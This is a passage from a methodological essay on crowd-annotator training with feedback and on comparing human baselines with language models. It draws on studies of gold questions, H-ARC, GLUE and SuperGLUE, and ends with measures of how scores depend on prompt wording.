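| One image in five is gold | 75.5 |
| Frequent gold images at first, fewer later | 75.7 |
| One image in five is gold, with a bonus for accuracy | 74.7 |
| Frequent at first, with running accuracy, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

Hettiachchi and colleagues also tried five set-ups without feedback that changed how they paid workers or divided the work. None beat the ordinary task, and some did much worse. Workers who got most of their pay as a bonus after the task averaged only 59.5.

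The schedule of gold images hardly affected average quality, but it did affect how quality changed over time. When all the gold images came at the start, quality declined as people did more work, just as it did without feedback, but it stayed steady when gold images kept coming. Someone who has learned to draw a tight box shouldn't lose that skill within a session, so the schedule seems to have affected effort more than skill. The workers had also read a warning that poor results on the gold images would exclude them from future tasks.

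However, selection is hard to rule out. The researchers blocked nobody in these conditions, but workers could annotate as many images as they liked, and many left after a few. The researchers welcomed this as a sign that the checks put some people off. If the careless workers left early, careful ones would have annotated a growing share of the later images, which would also keep quality steady.

The same problem is worse in the last condition in the table, which added a banner with the worker's running accuracy, two levels of bonus, extra gold images after a failure, and a block for workers who failed three gold images in a row and had a low average. It beat the no-feedback condition by 5.6 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 7.5%. Most of the extra gain came on images with many faces, and Hettiachchi and colleagues think the banner made people more careful with these. That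 is plausible, but blocking could have had a similar effect. If workers averaging 43 had supplied a tenth of the images under the earlier schedule, removing them would raise the average from 75.7 to 79.3 even if no one drew better boxes. Testing the banner without the blocks would have helped separate the two effects.

The smaller differences should also be interpreted cautiously because few people took part. Only 24 workers produced the results without feedback, and each could contribute many images. The significance tests treat these images as independent, which makes a difference of 2 points between two pools of workers look more certain than it is.

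Workers who recognise a visible gold image can also flag it for others, and browser plug-ins help them do so. Accuracy on gold questions may then rise while accuracy on ordinary items stays the same, so a requester should measure any gain on items that have never served as gold.

### Corrections compared with worked examples

Doroudi and colleagues compared ways of training Mechanical Turk workers to answer questions that take a chain of web searches. They assigned 1,872 workers to five conditions in turn as the workers arrived. Four groups did two training tasks before five test questions, and the fifth went straight to the test. In the "gold tasks" condition, workers tried each training question and then saw the correct answer with an expert's step-by-step solution. Workers in the "expert examples" condition only read those solutions. A third group practised without feedback, and a fourth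 judged earlier workers' solutions.

| Training | Answered at least one test question | Finished the test | Correct answers | Minutes per test question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% | 48% | 8.3 |
| Practice without feedback | 25% | 19% | 54% | 6.7 |
| Gold tasks | 26% | 19% | 51% | 6.7 |
| Expert examples | 52% | 39% | 61% | 9.6 |
| Judging others' solutions | 44% | 29% | 55% | 9.5 |

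Showing annotators the answers to their training questions had no detectable benefit. The most informative comparison is between the practice and gold groups, which attempted the same two training questions, lost about the same share of people, and differed only in whether they saw the answers afterwards. The group that saw the answers scored 3 points lower, but with roughly 400 test answers in each group, the 95% interval extends about 7 points either side of that difference.

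The gold group's 3-point gain over the untrained group is also weak evidence that the training helped. Half as many people reached a test question in the gold group as in the untrained group, and if weaker workers were more likely to give up during the training, selection alone could explain the gain.

The evidence for expert examples is much stronger. They raised accuracy by 13 points, and drop-out was almost the same as without training, so selection is unlikely to explain the gain. Skill doesn't fully explain it either, since workers who had read the examples spent over a minute longer on each question and wrote longer notes on their search. They rated the examples 4.1 out of 5 for explaining the task but only 3.3 for improving their search ability. The examples seem to have shown workers how thorough the requester wanted them to be, and may also have taught them some search strategy.

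Examples were also the cheapest training, at $0.20 per worker compared with $2.44 for gold tasks, although this leaves out the cost of writing the expert solutions.

Why did people gain so little from seeing their errors? Most of the test questions have a tempting answer that is only a step on the way to the correct one. The study reports what share of the wrong answers were of this kind, which makes it possible to split all the answers into three groups:

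| Question | Correct: untrained → gold tasks | Intermediate step: untrained → gold tasks | Other wrong answer: untrained → gold tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% → 84% | 20% → 5% | 13% → 11% |
| B | 43% → 26% | none identified | 57% → 74% |
| C | 50% → 62% | 16% → 10% | 34% → 28% |
| D | 53% → 59% | 17% → 12% | 30% → 29% |
| E | 29% → 25% | 28% → 12% | 43% → 63% |

Workers who had done gold tasks stopped at an intermediate step less often on all four questions where this was possible. On question A, that accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On question E, they avoided the intermediate answer but mostly gave another wrong answer. They seem to have learned from the correction to avoid one mistake, but not how to find the right answer.

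Doroudi and colleagues compare this to students who get their homework back with solutions and look only at what they got wrong. They suggest asking workers how the expert's approach differed from their own, but didn't test this.

Question B is the clearest case in which feedback may have done harm. Accuracy was 26% after gold tasks and 43% with no training. Fewer than 100 workers in the gold condition answered it, so the 26% has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points, and the gap is the most extreme of many comparisons. Harm is still plausible, because the answer is the name of a freeway and a searcher comes across many such names. Workers who got the training questions right may have thought they were doing well enough and accepted the first name that seemed to fit.

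In a second experiment, Doroudi and colleagues looked for a replacement for expert examples. In the first, people had done better after judging a long solution than a short one, and whether the solution was correct had made no clear difference. Language models likewise kept most of the benefit of solved examples when the labels were random. In the second experiment, workers who judged a short solution followed by a long one scored 59%, the same as those who read expert examples. A subgroup of 34 who happened to get two fairly long solutions scored 69%, but the researchers picked out that subgroup after seeing the first results, so this finding needs a fresh test.

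Correction may work better on simpler tasks. In *Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks* (Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase, 2015), 1,200 workers found information, detected spam, judged sentiment or transcribed images. Some received training whenever they made an error, some before they started, and some not at all. Trained workers did up to 5% better and finished up to 41% faster. The training also drove out malicious workers, which may explain part of the gain. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that every question in this experiment served as a gold question. A requester who already had all the answers would not need annotators, so workers in real projects will be corrected less often.

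### Help that ends with the task

Help can improve people's work while they receive it without improving what they later do alone. In *Working in Pairs* (2018), crowd workers did significantly better work when they could talk to a peer than when they worked alone, but the conversations had little effect on their later independent work of the same kind. If the study had measured quality only during the conversations, readers might have mistaken the improvement for learning.

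Asking people whether they have learned something cannot replace testing them later. In *Exploring the Effects of Goal Setting When Training for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Rechkemmer and Yin randomly assigned workers different kinds of goals during training. The goals changed how much workers thought they had learned, but had no effect on how much they learned or how well they did afterwards.

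### Learning the requester's answers

Gygli and Ferrari's practice phase mostly taught annotators the definitions on a list of object names. Someone who says "oven" where the list has "stove", or "traffic signal" where it has "traffic light", has recognised the object but not used the list's name for it. In early trials, annotators missed more objects than with an interface that displayed the list. After training, they missed no more than annotators using such an interface on the 80-name list, but somewhat more on the 200-name list. With 200 names, the share of their answers that were on the list rose from 96.3% during training to 97.5% in the real work.

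The size of the training effect is unknown because the final experiments had no untrained comparison group and the pass mark excluded anyone who never reached it. This may not matter to a requester who wants consistent labels, but it does matter to someone who wants to use the scores to measure how well people recognise objects.

Feedback can also teach people what is typical of a particular dataset. Martynov, Garimella and West (2020), in *Human biases in body measurement estimation*, asked crowd workers to guess the weight and height of people in photographs. In one version, workers saw the true values and their own error after each guess. Single guesses were off by an average of 10.4 kg and 6.5 cm with this feedback, compared with 11.4 kg and 7.0 cm without it. Errors shrank as workers saw more images with feedback but stayed the same without it, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain.

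Martynov and colleagues averaged all the guesses for each image, as someone collecting labels would. With feedback, the error in these averages fell from 8.8 to 8.1 kg for weight but only from 5.2 to 5.1 cm for height. The 95% intervals with and without feedback overlap for both measures. Both versions used the same 500 images, so comparing the errors image by image would have given a more precise estimate of the difference.

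To find out what the workers had learned, it helps to look at how they guess. Workers overestimate light people and underestimate heavy ones, as if they were pulling each guess towards a weight they consider normal. Martynov and colleagues model this as

guess = α × reference + (1 − α) × true value + random error

where the reference is the worker's idea of a normal weight and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. Suppose a worker has a reference of 75 kg and an α of 0.4. For someone who weighs 95 kg, her guess will average 87 kg. If feedback moves her reference to 85 kg, it will average 91 kg, which halves the error. But for someone who weighs 60 kg, her average guess will go from 66 to 70 kg, which is worse. She hasn't become any better at reading photographs. She has learned that the people in this dataset tend to be heavy.

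Something like this happened to workers from Asian countries, mostly India. Their references started below the dataset's averages for weight and height and moved towards them with feedback. The references of European and American workers barely changed. With feedback, workers also usually guessed better when the person in the previous image was of the same gender and a similar size. This effect was marginal without feedback. Workers may have used the last correct answer as a starting point, which helps only if the next person is similar.

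The choice of gold questions can bias annotators in the same way. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Le and colleagues in which workers judging search results did best when the visible gold questions covered the possible labels evenly. If the office showed its annotators only missed complaints, they could start labelling other messages as complaints too. Testing them only on more fault reports would hide this, because "complaint" would always be the correct label. The office would need a test set with the usual mix of messages.

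### Three attempts at the same puzzle

In the experiments on annotators, people moved on to a new item after each correction, whereas LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, let participants retry the same item. They gave 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers puzzles from ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most participants got five random puzzles, either from the 400 in the training set or from the 400 harder ones in the evaluation set. They had three attempts at each puzzle and learned only whether each attempt was right.

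| Puzzles | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within two | Solved within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| Evaluation set | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |

On the training puzzles, people who failed the first time solved about 32% of those puzzles on the second attempt and 13% of the remaining ones on the third. On the evaluation set, the figures are 24% and 10%. Blind guessing, which greatly raises scores on multiple-choice retries, plays no role here, since even a grid of nine cells with ten colours can be filled in a billion ways.

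These gains may not all come from the feedback, because a second attempt also brings more time and a chance to fix a slip. Incorrect grids of the right size differed from the correct one in about a fifth of their cells on average, and some presumably had only a few wrongly coloured cells. Participants also had to describe the rule in writing after their first attempt, before they knew whether the attempt was right, and this may have made some of them notice a mistake. Later in the study, the software also rejected repeated answers, which until then had made up about 8% of incorrect second and third attempts.

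The pattern of gains across attempts doesn't show what caused them either. If every attempt at a training puzzle had the same 59.9% chance of success, people would solve 84% within two attempts and 94% within three. The real figures are much lower, but feedback may still have helped. People who fail at first tend to be weaker solvers with harder puzzles, so their later attempts would succeed less often in any case.

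The no-feedback baseline for model retries would also work for people, with a second group giving three different answers without being told whether any was right. If the group that received verdicts did better, part of the gain could still come from extra motivation to look for another rule. A test of lasting learning would compare people's first attempts on their first and fifth puzzles. Because the puzzles came at random, better first attempts by the same people on the fifth puzzle would mean that they had improved with experience, but the second group would still be needed to separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

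Drop-out makes all these figures less certain. On the evaluation set, 242 of 946 participants didn't finish. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the three-attempt score would have been 55.9% if these people had failed all their missing puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them all. That difference is about as large as the gain from the second attempt. Few studies of annotator training report such a range, though it would be useful wherever feedback causes people to drop out.

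LeGris and colleagues conclude that people learn from minimal feedback better than machines do. On the evaluation set, a second attempt raised the human score by a relative 26%, compared with 7% and 9% for two 2024 systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o respectively. But the GPT-4o system sampled about 8,000 programs and picked its top three answers by a vote. Its second answer was the runner-up in that vote, not a response to being told the first was wrong, so its 9% gain doesn't measure learning from feedback.

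## Comparing humans and models given the same help

People in the ARC comparison got feedback between attempts, but the GPT-4o system didn't. Mismatches like this are common when researchers compare people with models, and some are large enough to determine which side scores higher.

### A ranking that changed with the number of examples

GLUE is a collection of nine tasks that test understanding of English sentences, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowd workers to measure how well people do on these tasks. For each task, a worker read short instructions and labelled 20 practice examples, and could click to see the correct labels. The test had 500 items per task (145 for the smallest), and the majority label among five workers counted as the human answer.

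People averaged 87.1 over the nine tasks. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, averaged 80.5 after fine-tuning on each task's full training set, which ranged from 634 to 393,000 examples. Nangia and Bowman then repeated the fine-tuning with fewer examples. The table shows the averages, along with the results for Quora Question Pairs, a task that involves judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

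| | Labelled examples per task | Accuracy on Quora pairs | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, five votes | 20 | 80.4% | 87.1 |
| BERT | up to 500 | 75.4% | 68.5 |
| BERT | up to 1,000 | 77.8% | 70.7 |
| BERT | up to 5,000 | 82.2% | 75.8 |
| BERT | all (364,000 for Quora) | 89.3% | 80.5 |

Whether people or BERT did better at spotting duplicate questions in the Quora pairs depended on how many examples BERT was given. BERT did worse than people with 1,000 examples and better with 5,000, but both gaps were small and could be due to chance, since the human figure comes from 500 items and has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. People's 5-point lead when BERT had 500 examples and BERT's 9-point lead when it had all of them are less likely to be due to chance.

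A shortage of training data also explains much of the human lead in the overall average. The two tasks with the fewest training examples, RTE and WNLI, contribute about 6 of the 6.6 points by which people beat the fully trained BERT. (WNLI also reuses some training sentences with the opposite label, which penalises a model for memorising them.)

Even the version of BERT trained on 500 examples had 25 times as many as the workers. But the workers had a lifetime's experience of English and could read the instructions, while BERT had to learn each task from labeled examples alone.

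The instructions were part of the problem on the Quora pairs, because Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short ones that matched the dataset's labels. The line between "same question" and "different question" was a convention, like the transport office's rule about faults, and thousands of examples conveyed it better than a page of instructions.

### What five votes add

BERT gave one answer per item, while the human score combined five people. If each annotator is right with probability p on a two-way choice, and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right with probability

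P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover three, four and five correct votes. For p = 0.8 they are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 0.942.

| One annotator | Majority of five |
|---|---|
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

A model that scores 88% would therefore beat the typical annotator in this example by 8 points and lose to the panel by 6. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the first compares the model with an individual person. When annotators are right less than 50% of the time, voting lowers accuracy.

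Real annotators share some of their errors, and voting can't remove those. Suppose 15% of the office's messages depend on the convention about faults, and every annotator gets them wrong because none knows the convention. If each annotator still averages 80% overall, she must be right about 94% of the time on the other messages. A vote of five then corrects nearly every error on those messages but none on the 15%, so the panel scores 85% instead of the 94% it would score if the annotators' errors were independent.

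The GLUE results suggest that workers shared some errors. Nangia and Bowman found that when all five workers agreed on a Quora pair, their answer still differed from the official label 10.6% of the time. If every worker had been equally likely to err on every pair, independently of the others, the majority score of 80.4% would imply that unanimous answers were wrong only about 2.5% of the time. On many pairs, the workers therefore seem to have shared an interpretation of the task that differed from the one used for the labels, although wrong labels and trick questions would produce the same pattern.

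Nangia and Bowman also argued that vague instructions had lowered the workers' scores. Their evidence was that BERT's lead over people shrank from 8.9 points to 3.1 on the unanimous Quora items. This argument is weaker, because choosing items on which people agree raises human scores whatever the cause of their errors.

A tester can imitate a human panel's vote by sampling several answers from a model and taking the most common one. Five answers from one model probably share more errors than answers from five people, so the method doesn't fully match a human panel. Reporting both the panel's score and the average score of its members is simpler.

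### Practice and selection in SuperGLUE

By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the human score of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a harder set of eight tasks. They took human scores for four of the tasks from earlier work and hired crowd workers to do the other four.

In a practice phase much like visible gold, these workers labelled up to 30 items and checked each answer against the correct label. Those who completed at least five items and scored at or above the median of all workers could go on to the test, where the human answer was again the majority answer of five workers.

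The result describes a vote among the workers who looked like the better half, but five items are too few to tell whether they were. Someone who is right 80% of the time in the long run gets all five right a third of the time, and three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. The GLUE cut-off was even looser. Workers needed 65% on the 20 practice items, which someone guessing at random on a two-way task would reach 13% of the time, and they could change their answers after seeing the correct ones. Nangia and Bowman meant the cut-off only to encourage some effort.

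Models also go through selection. The top entry on a leaderboard is the best of many attempts by many teams, but nobody searched for the best crowd worker in the same way. SuperGLUE, for example, allowed each user six submissions a month.

The choice of tasks also affected the comparison. Wang and colleagues tested people and BERT on candidate tasks and dropped those where people did badly or BERT scored too close to them. On one rejected task, which asks whether two similar sentences are exact paraphrases, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. On another, which asks whether a question posted on Quora is sincere, people and BERT scored almost the same, and the researchers had found it hard to train people to do well. This selection was reasonable for a benchmark meant to leave models room to improve, but it means the nearly 20-point human lead at launch can't be used to estimate how far people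 were ahead on language tasks in general.

### When systems passed the human baseline

By 2023, the best systems scored higher than people on 6 of the 10 SuperGLUE tests (eight tasks plus two diagnostic sets). Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where the human scores came from and concluded that these scores couldn't support claims of superhuman ability.

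Their most prominent complaint is that systems answered the full test sets while people answered only a sample, often of 100 items. A random sample of that size favours neither side, but it makes the human score imprecise. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The best system's score of 92.4% is within that margin. On COPA, a test about causes and effects, people scored 100%, but a panel with a true error rate of 3% would still answer all 100 items correctly about one time in twenty.

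The tasks also differed in how they combined annotators' answers. WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its human score of 80% is the average of individual annotators' scores, while most of the other tasks used a majority vote. If WiC had taken the majority vote of five annotators who erred independently, the human score would have been about 94%, and people would have led the best system by 16 points instead of 2. The score would have been lower if the annotators tended to make the same errors, as the Quora workers seem to have done.

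Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on the tasks that Wang and colleagues ran themselves. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay hurt human scores. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the tasks also differ in many other ways. Declerck and colleagues add that reports often leave out how many annotators took part, who they were and how they were trained.

Some of the official answers are wrong. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. In a reading task, the candidate answers "Mass of the object" and "The object's mass" have opposite labels. A careful reader loses points on items like these, while a system can sometimes gain them by learning similar quirks if its training examples contain them.

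Earlier comparisons gave BERT far more help than the humans had, but comparisons can also be unfair to the system. Declerck and colleagues also cite results for ChatGPT, which scored 58.0% on COPA and 85.2% on RTE without any solved examples, against 100% and 93.6% for people. They conclude that ChatGPT was still far from human level. But the people had more help than ChatGPT, because they had practised on up to 30 items for COPA and 20 for RTE with the correct answers available.

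Declerck and colleagues acknowledge that their critique doesn't show that people are still better than the systems, and that nobody could say so without a fairer test.

### Whose answers the key represents

People may disagree with a task's official answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task about recognising supportive language, they agreed only 45% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from a coin flip.

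One item in that task is the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official label is "unsupportive", but participants rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. A model that scored 90% on this task would far exceed the human baseline, mainly because it agreed with whoever wrote the labels.

The 69.7% may understate agreement somewhat, because participants rated each option on a sliding scale and the researchers had to convert the ratings into right and wrong answers. The benchmarks normally ask models to pick one option, so the response format is another condition to match when comparing people with models.

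Ying and colleagues use these results to distinguish a human-level system, which gets as many answers right as people do, from a human-like one, which also makes similar errors and is unsure about the same items. A system meant to be human-like should be compared with the whole spread of people's answers. The researchers accept that this comparison makes little sense for a task such as proving theorems, where copying human mistakes has no value.

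### What people know about tests

A participant who opens a task on a crowd-work site already knows that someone wants an answer, that she gives it by clicking the buttons, and that a strange question probably has an intended reading. A language model may not have the same expectations.

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested how people and models react when the instruction doesn't fit the task. Each item had two sentences with an instruction between them, and the hidden task was to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first. Some instructions asked for this judgement. Others were irrelevant, such as a remark that inflections (grammatical word endings) are annoying. A third kind was misleading, such as a request to judge whether the two sentences meant the same. For the misleading instructions, the researchers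 chose sentence pairs for which the stated and hidden tasks had opposite answers.

To keep the test zero-shot for people, each participant answered only one test item, before any control questions and without feedback. About 500 people remained after the researchers excluded 93 who had answered suspiciously fast. The researchers also tested T0++ and Flan-T5, two instruction-trained models with 11 billion parameters each, along with GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

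When the instruction was an irrelevant remark about Middle English, people got the hidden task right 79% of the time and the models between 67% and 83%. People apparently did well because checking whether one sentence supports the other is a natural guess about what the tester wants. Earlier researchers had treated good scores under irrelevant instructions as a sign that models don't really read them, but the human scores make that less clear.

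Most people followed the misleading instructions, so they scored badly on the hidden task. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the hidden task anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall, but its results varied a lot between instructions. When the instruction asked whether the sentences meant the same, for example, GPT-4 got every item right on the hidden task, while people scored 0. Each misleading instruction had only five items, so the result for any one instruction is weak evidence.

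Webson and colleagues also write that models largely match people in the few-shot setting, but they have much less evidence for this. In a pilot, eight students each answered 32 items in a row under a single instruction, and learned after each item whether they had got the hidden task right. There were five instructions, so only one or two students saw each one. The comparison with models relies on earlier experiments, in which models given examples scored about the same whether the instruction was useful, irrelevant or misleading.

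The pilot shows that feedback can override an instruction. A student told to judge paraphrases soon worked out from the feedback that the second sentence could count as correct without covering everything in the first, which was the hidden task. A student with the same instruction but no feedback kept judging paraphrases. When the instruction was about grammar, one student found the hidden task and another stayed confused to the end. In terms of the Bayesian account of solved examples, the feedback moved most students from one reading of the task to another, but the grammar instruction made the right reading hard to find.

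Lampinen argued in 2022 that zero-shot testing puts models at a disadvantage that has little to do with ability. A model fresh from training on web text has learned to continue all kinds of documents, so it might follow a test question with a blank line for a student to fill in, or with a joke about the question. A few solved examples establish which kind of document it is continuing, which people know from the start. Psychologists also usually give their participants practice trials. Webson and colleagues agree that few-shot tests are probably better for studying what a model can do.

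This argument is strongest for models without instruction training. Webson and colleagues tested only models trained to answer requests, as today's chatbots are, so these models should already respond to a question with an answer. If they lack anything without an example, it is more likely to be the convention for a particular task, which people don't know either.

Zero-shot failures also matter to users, because most people don't include solved examples when they type a request into a chatbot. If the model misreads the request, the fact that it would have understood with examples doesn't help them. The few-shot score is more relevant to a company that writes one prompt and runs it on a million messages.

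### Difficulties unrelated to the ability

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, treat this problem as a case of auxiliary task demands, a concept they take from research on children. An auxiliary task demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability the tester wants to measure. Babies of six to nine months look at an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required them to speak would not measure what they know. Removing such a demand is different from making the task easier. Larger numbers make a sum harder, whereas turning the sum into a story adds an auxiliary demand.

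Hu and Frank measured four abilities in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions. They tested each ability with a low-demand and a high-demand method. For grammar, the low-demand test was whether the model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. In the high-demand test, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was better. For word prediction, they compared the probability the model gave the next word with and without first asking it what word comes next. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared having the model choose among given answers with having it write its own.

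Where both methods yield an accuracy, the demand gap is the difference in log-odds,

gap = log( a / (1 − a) ) − log( b / (1 − b) )

where a is the accuracy with low demands and b the accuracy with high demands. A model that falls from 60% to 20% has a gap of 1.8, and one that falls from 95% to 90% has a gap of 0.7. Gaps were generally smaller in larger models, and the link with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. The Pythia models, which had far less training data than the others, mostly didn't follow the pattern. In one 7-billion-parameter model that Hu and Frank tested at ten points during its training, the low-demand methods revealed both of the abilities they checked earlier than the high-demand ones did.

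Part of the gap for reasoning probably comes from guessing. A model that knows nothing is right half the time when it chooses between two answers and almost never when it has to write one, so it would show a large demand gap despite having no hidden ability. Hu and Frank's statistical model doesn't correct for guessing. The grammar and word-prediction results don't have this problem, because guessing either helps equally under both methods or plays no part. The effect of model size was very clear for word prediction but only just significant for grammar.

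People face auxiliary demands too. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), participants read complicated sentences one word at a time, at 0.4 seconds per word. They then had 5 seconds to answer a question, and a late answer counted as wrong. They couldn't reread earlier words, whereas a language model can refer to any word in its prompt. The timing suits a study of how people process sentences, but it means a model's higher score might reflect better access to the text instead of better understanding.

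Identical instructions can still make an unequal test. One remedy is to give models the warm-up that people get. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) did this with the n-back task, a memory test in which the participant sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier. The researchers gave models short practice sequences with feedback, and moved on once a model had answered correctly twice in a row. With the warm-up, Gemma-2-27B did better when n was 2 but worse when n was 3. Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 99% for n = 2 but dropped clearly for n = 3. Practice that clears up a misunderstanding for people can evidently affect a model differently, perhaps by giving it a pattern to copy.

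### Recent studies with matched help

*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent attempt to give people and models the same examples. The study used records of a game in which one player describes one of 12 abstract shapes and the others have to pick it out. Over six rounds, the players developed private shorthand for the shapes. New participants then read these conversations one description at a time and guessed the shape. Four open models from 2024 and 2025 that can process both images and text did the same task with the earlier descriptions in their prompts.

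People did better than the models at first. Without earlier descriptions, the models scored only slightly above the 8% expected from guessing. With the group's preceding conversation in the prompt, they quickly reached about 80%. With conversations from other groups, they reached only 30% to 50%, so most of the gain came from learning that group's shorthand, and less from getting used to the task.

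The comparison is still uneven. Tan and colleagues note that the models saw the correct shape for every earlier description, while people learned only whether their own guess was right. For someone guessing blindly among 12 shapes, being told "right" or "wrong" gives about 0.4 bits of information on average, while seeing the correct shape gives about 3.6. Someone who guesses right learns the correct shape either way, so the models' advantage was greatest for the shapes that people got wrong. Showing people the correct shape after each guess would remove this advantage.

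The scoring also differed, because a person's guess was either right or wrong, while a model's accuracy was the probability it gave to the correct shape. A model that gave the correct shape a 60% probability every time would score 60%, although it would pick that shape every time if it had to choose. This puts the models at a disadvantage, at least where they tend to favour the right shape. The two mismatches bias the comparison in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown.

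The same help can also benefit people and models by different amounts. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and a computational model learned to play simple games, either from experience alone or with written advice that the model had generated. The advice raised people's performance over the course of learning by 0.15 on a normalised scale and the model's by 0.088. When people wrote the advice instead, the model had difficulty learning from it in some games, because people described the rules imprecisely or left some out.

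It is harder to give people and models equal time than to give them the same text. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports an hour-long competition in which 46 people each played 100 games of 2 to 15 rounds, which left them at most about 4 seconds per round on average. Language models received matching instructions and played a text version of the game. Some models had to answer with a single token, some could write up to 500 tokens of reasoning first, and some could reason at length. With long reasoning, models matched or exceeded people in the inference part of the task but not in the sampling part. There is no obvious way to equate a person's 4 seconds with a model's thousands of tokens, so it is sensible to report several settings, as this study does.

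*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) tested models under two sets of instructions. In the first run, models rated sentences under the exact wording that human participants had read. In the second, the instructions told them to keep each rating between 1 and 10 and justify it in a sentence. Comparing the two runs can show whether a difference between people and models depends on wording meant for people.

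### Three standards of fairness

These studies use different ideas of what a fair comparison is. The transport office can illustrate them. So far it has a score of 84% for the model with three solved examples and 80% for the annotators with instructions alone, which isn't a fair comparison under any of the three. Suppose it runs the missing tests:

| Standard | Help for the annotators | Help for the model | Annotators | Model |
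|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical conditions | The instruction sheet | The same sheet, word for word | 80% | 71% |
| Equal information | The sheet, three examples, a minute to learn the buttons | The sheet, three examples, a line that sets the answer format | 83% | 84% |
| Each side's best conditions | Paid training with feedback, five votes | 200 examples, a prompt tuned on other messages | 95% | 91% |

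Under identical conditions, people and models get the same text, number of attempts and scoring rule. This shows how each responds to the test as it stands. It suits Webson and colleagues, who wanted to know whether models react to odd instructions as people do, and an office that plans to give a model its existing instruction sheet. It is a poor guide to ability, because wording that is natural for one group may confuse the other.

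The standard of equal information gives both sides the same facts about the task, in a form each can use. It shows which side does more with the same help. In the example, the two sides differ by one point, and 500 messages are too few to establish a difference that small. The model gained 13 points over the first row and the annotators gained 3, but some of the model's gain may come from the line about the answer format. The office would have to test that line and the examples separately to find out.

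This standard equalises only the help the tester gives. People bring prior experience, such as years of riding buses, and the test itself may have been in a model's training data. Declerck and colleagues cite a question-answering system whose accuracy on one test fell from 76% to under 2% when neither the question nor its answer had appeared in the training data. The tester then has to decide which prior knowledge counts as part of the ability and which counts as a leak.

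Under the best-conditions standard, each side gets whatever helps it most, including tools. This shows which could do the job better, though an employer would also want to know the costs. It is hard to tell when either side has reached its best. Model developers spend months on prompts and training, while human baselines often come from crowd workers given 20 examples. On GLUE's grammar task, crowd workers scored 66.4, and linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. The fully trained BERT scored 60.5 and its strongest rival at the time scored 65.4, so people led that rival by 1 point or about 6, depending on who took the test.

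GLUE's headline comparison doesn't fit any of the three standards, because BERT had all the training data and people had only a short briefing. It can still support some conclusions, since a mismatch matters most when it favours the winner. On RTE, people with 20 examples scored 93.6% and BERT with 2,500 scored 70.1%. Combining five votes raised the human score, but the independence formula puts individual accuracy at about 79%, still above BERT's. BERT's win on the Quora pairs is harder to interpret, because it had 364,000 examples and the workers' instructions didn't match the labels.

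When people and models can't be tested under the same conditions, a report can at least state how the conditions differ. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks this of developers who publish a human baseline. For the office, that would mean printing the help each side received next to its score, as in the table above.

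## Measuring success over many prompts

To find out how a score depends on the prompt's wording, a tester has to ask each question in several ways and report how the results are distributed. Printing the prompt next to the score shows only which wording produced it. Spread and rank correlation describe how changing the prompt affects results on a whole test, while other measures start with the results on each question.

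### Accessibility

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, define the accessibility of a question as

A = probability of a correct answer to a randomly chosen wording of the question

The wordings must all ask for the same thing, and the model, instructions, tools and scoring rule must stay fixed. Suppose passengers ask the transport office's chatbot, in their own words, whether dogs need a ticket. If the chatbot answers 6 of 8 wordings correctly, the estimated accessibility of that question is 0.75.

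Averaging A over all the questions gives the mean accessibility, the chance of success on a random question in a random wording. Faghih and colleagues also report the latent share, which is the share of questions a model solves under at least one wording, and the reliable share, which is the share it solves under every wording. If the benchmark's own wording is among those tested, accuracy on it always lies between the reliable and latent shares.

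Two more measures describe what happens over k wordings of the same question, drawn independently:

Access@k = E[ 1 − (1 − A)^k ]

Reliable@k = E[ A^k ]

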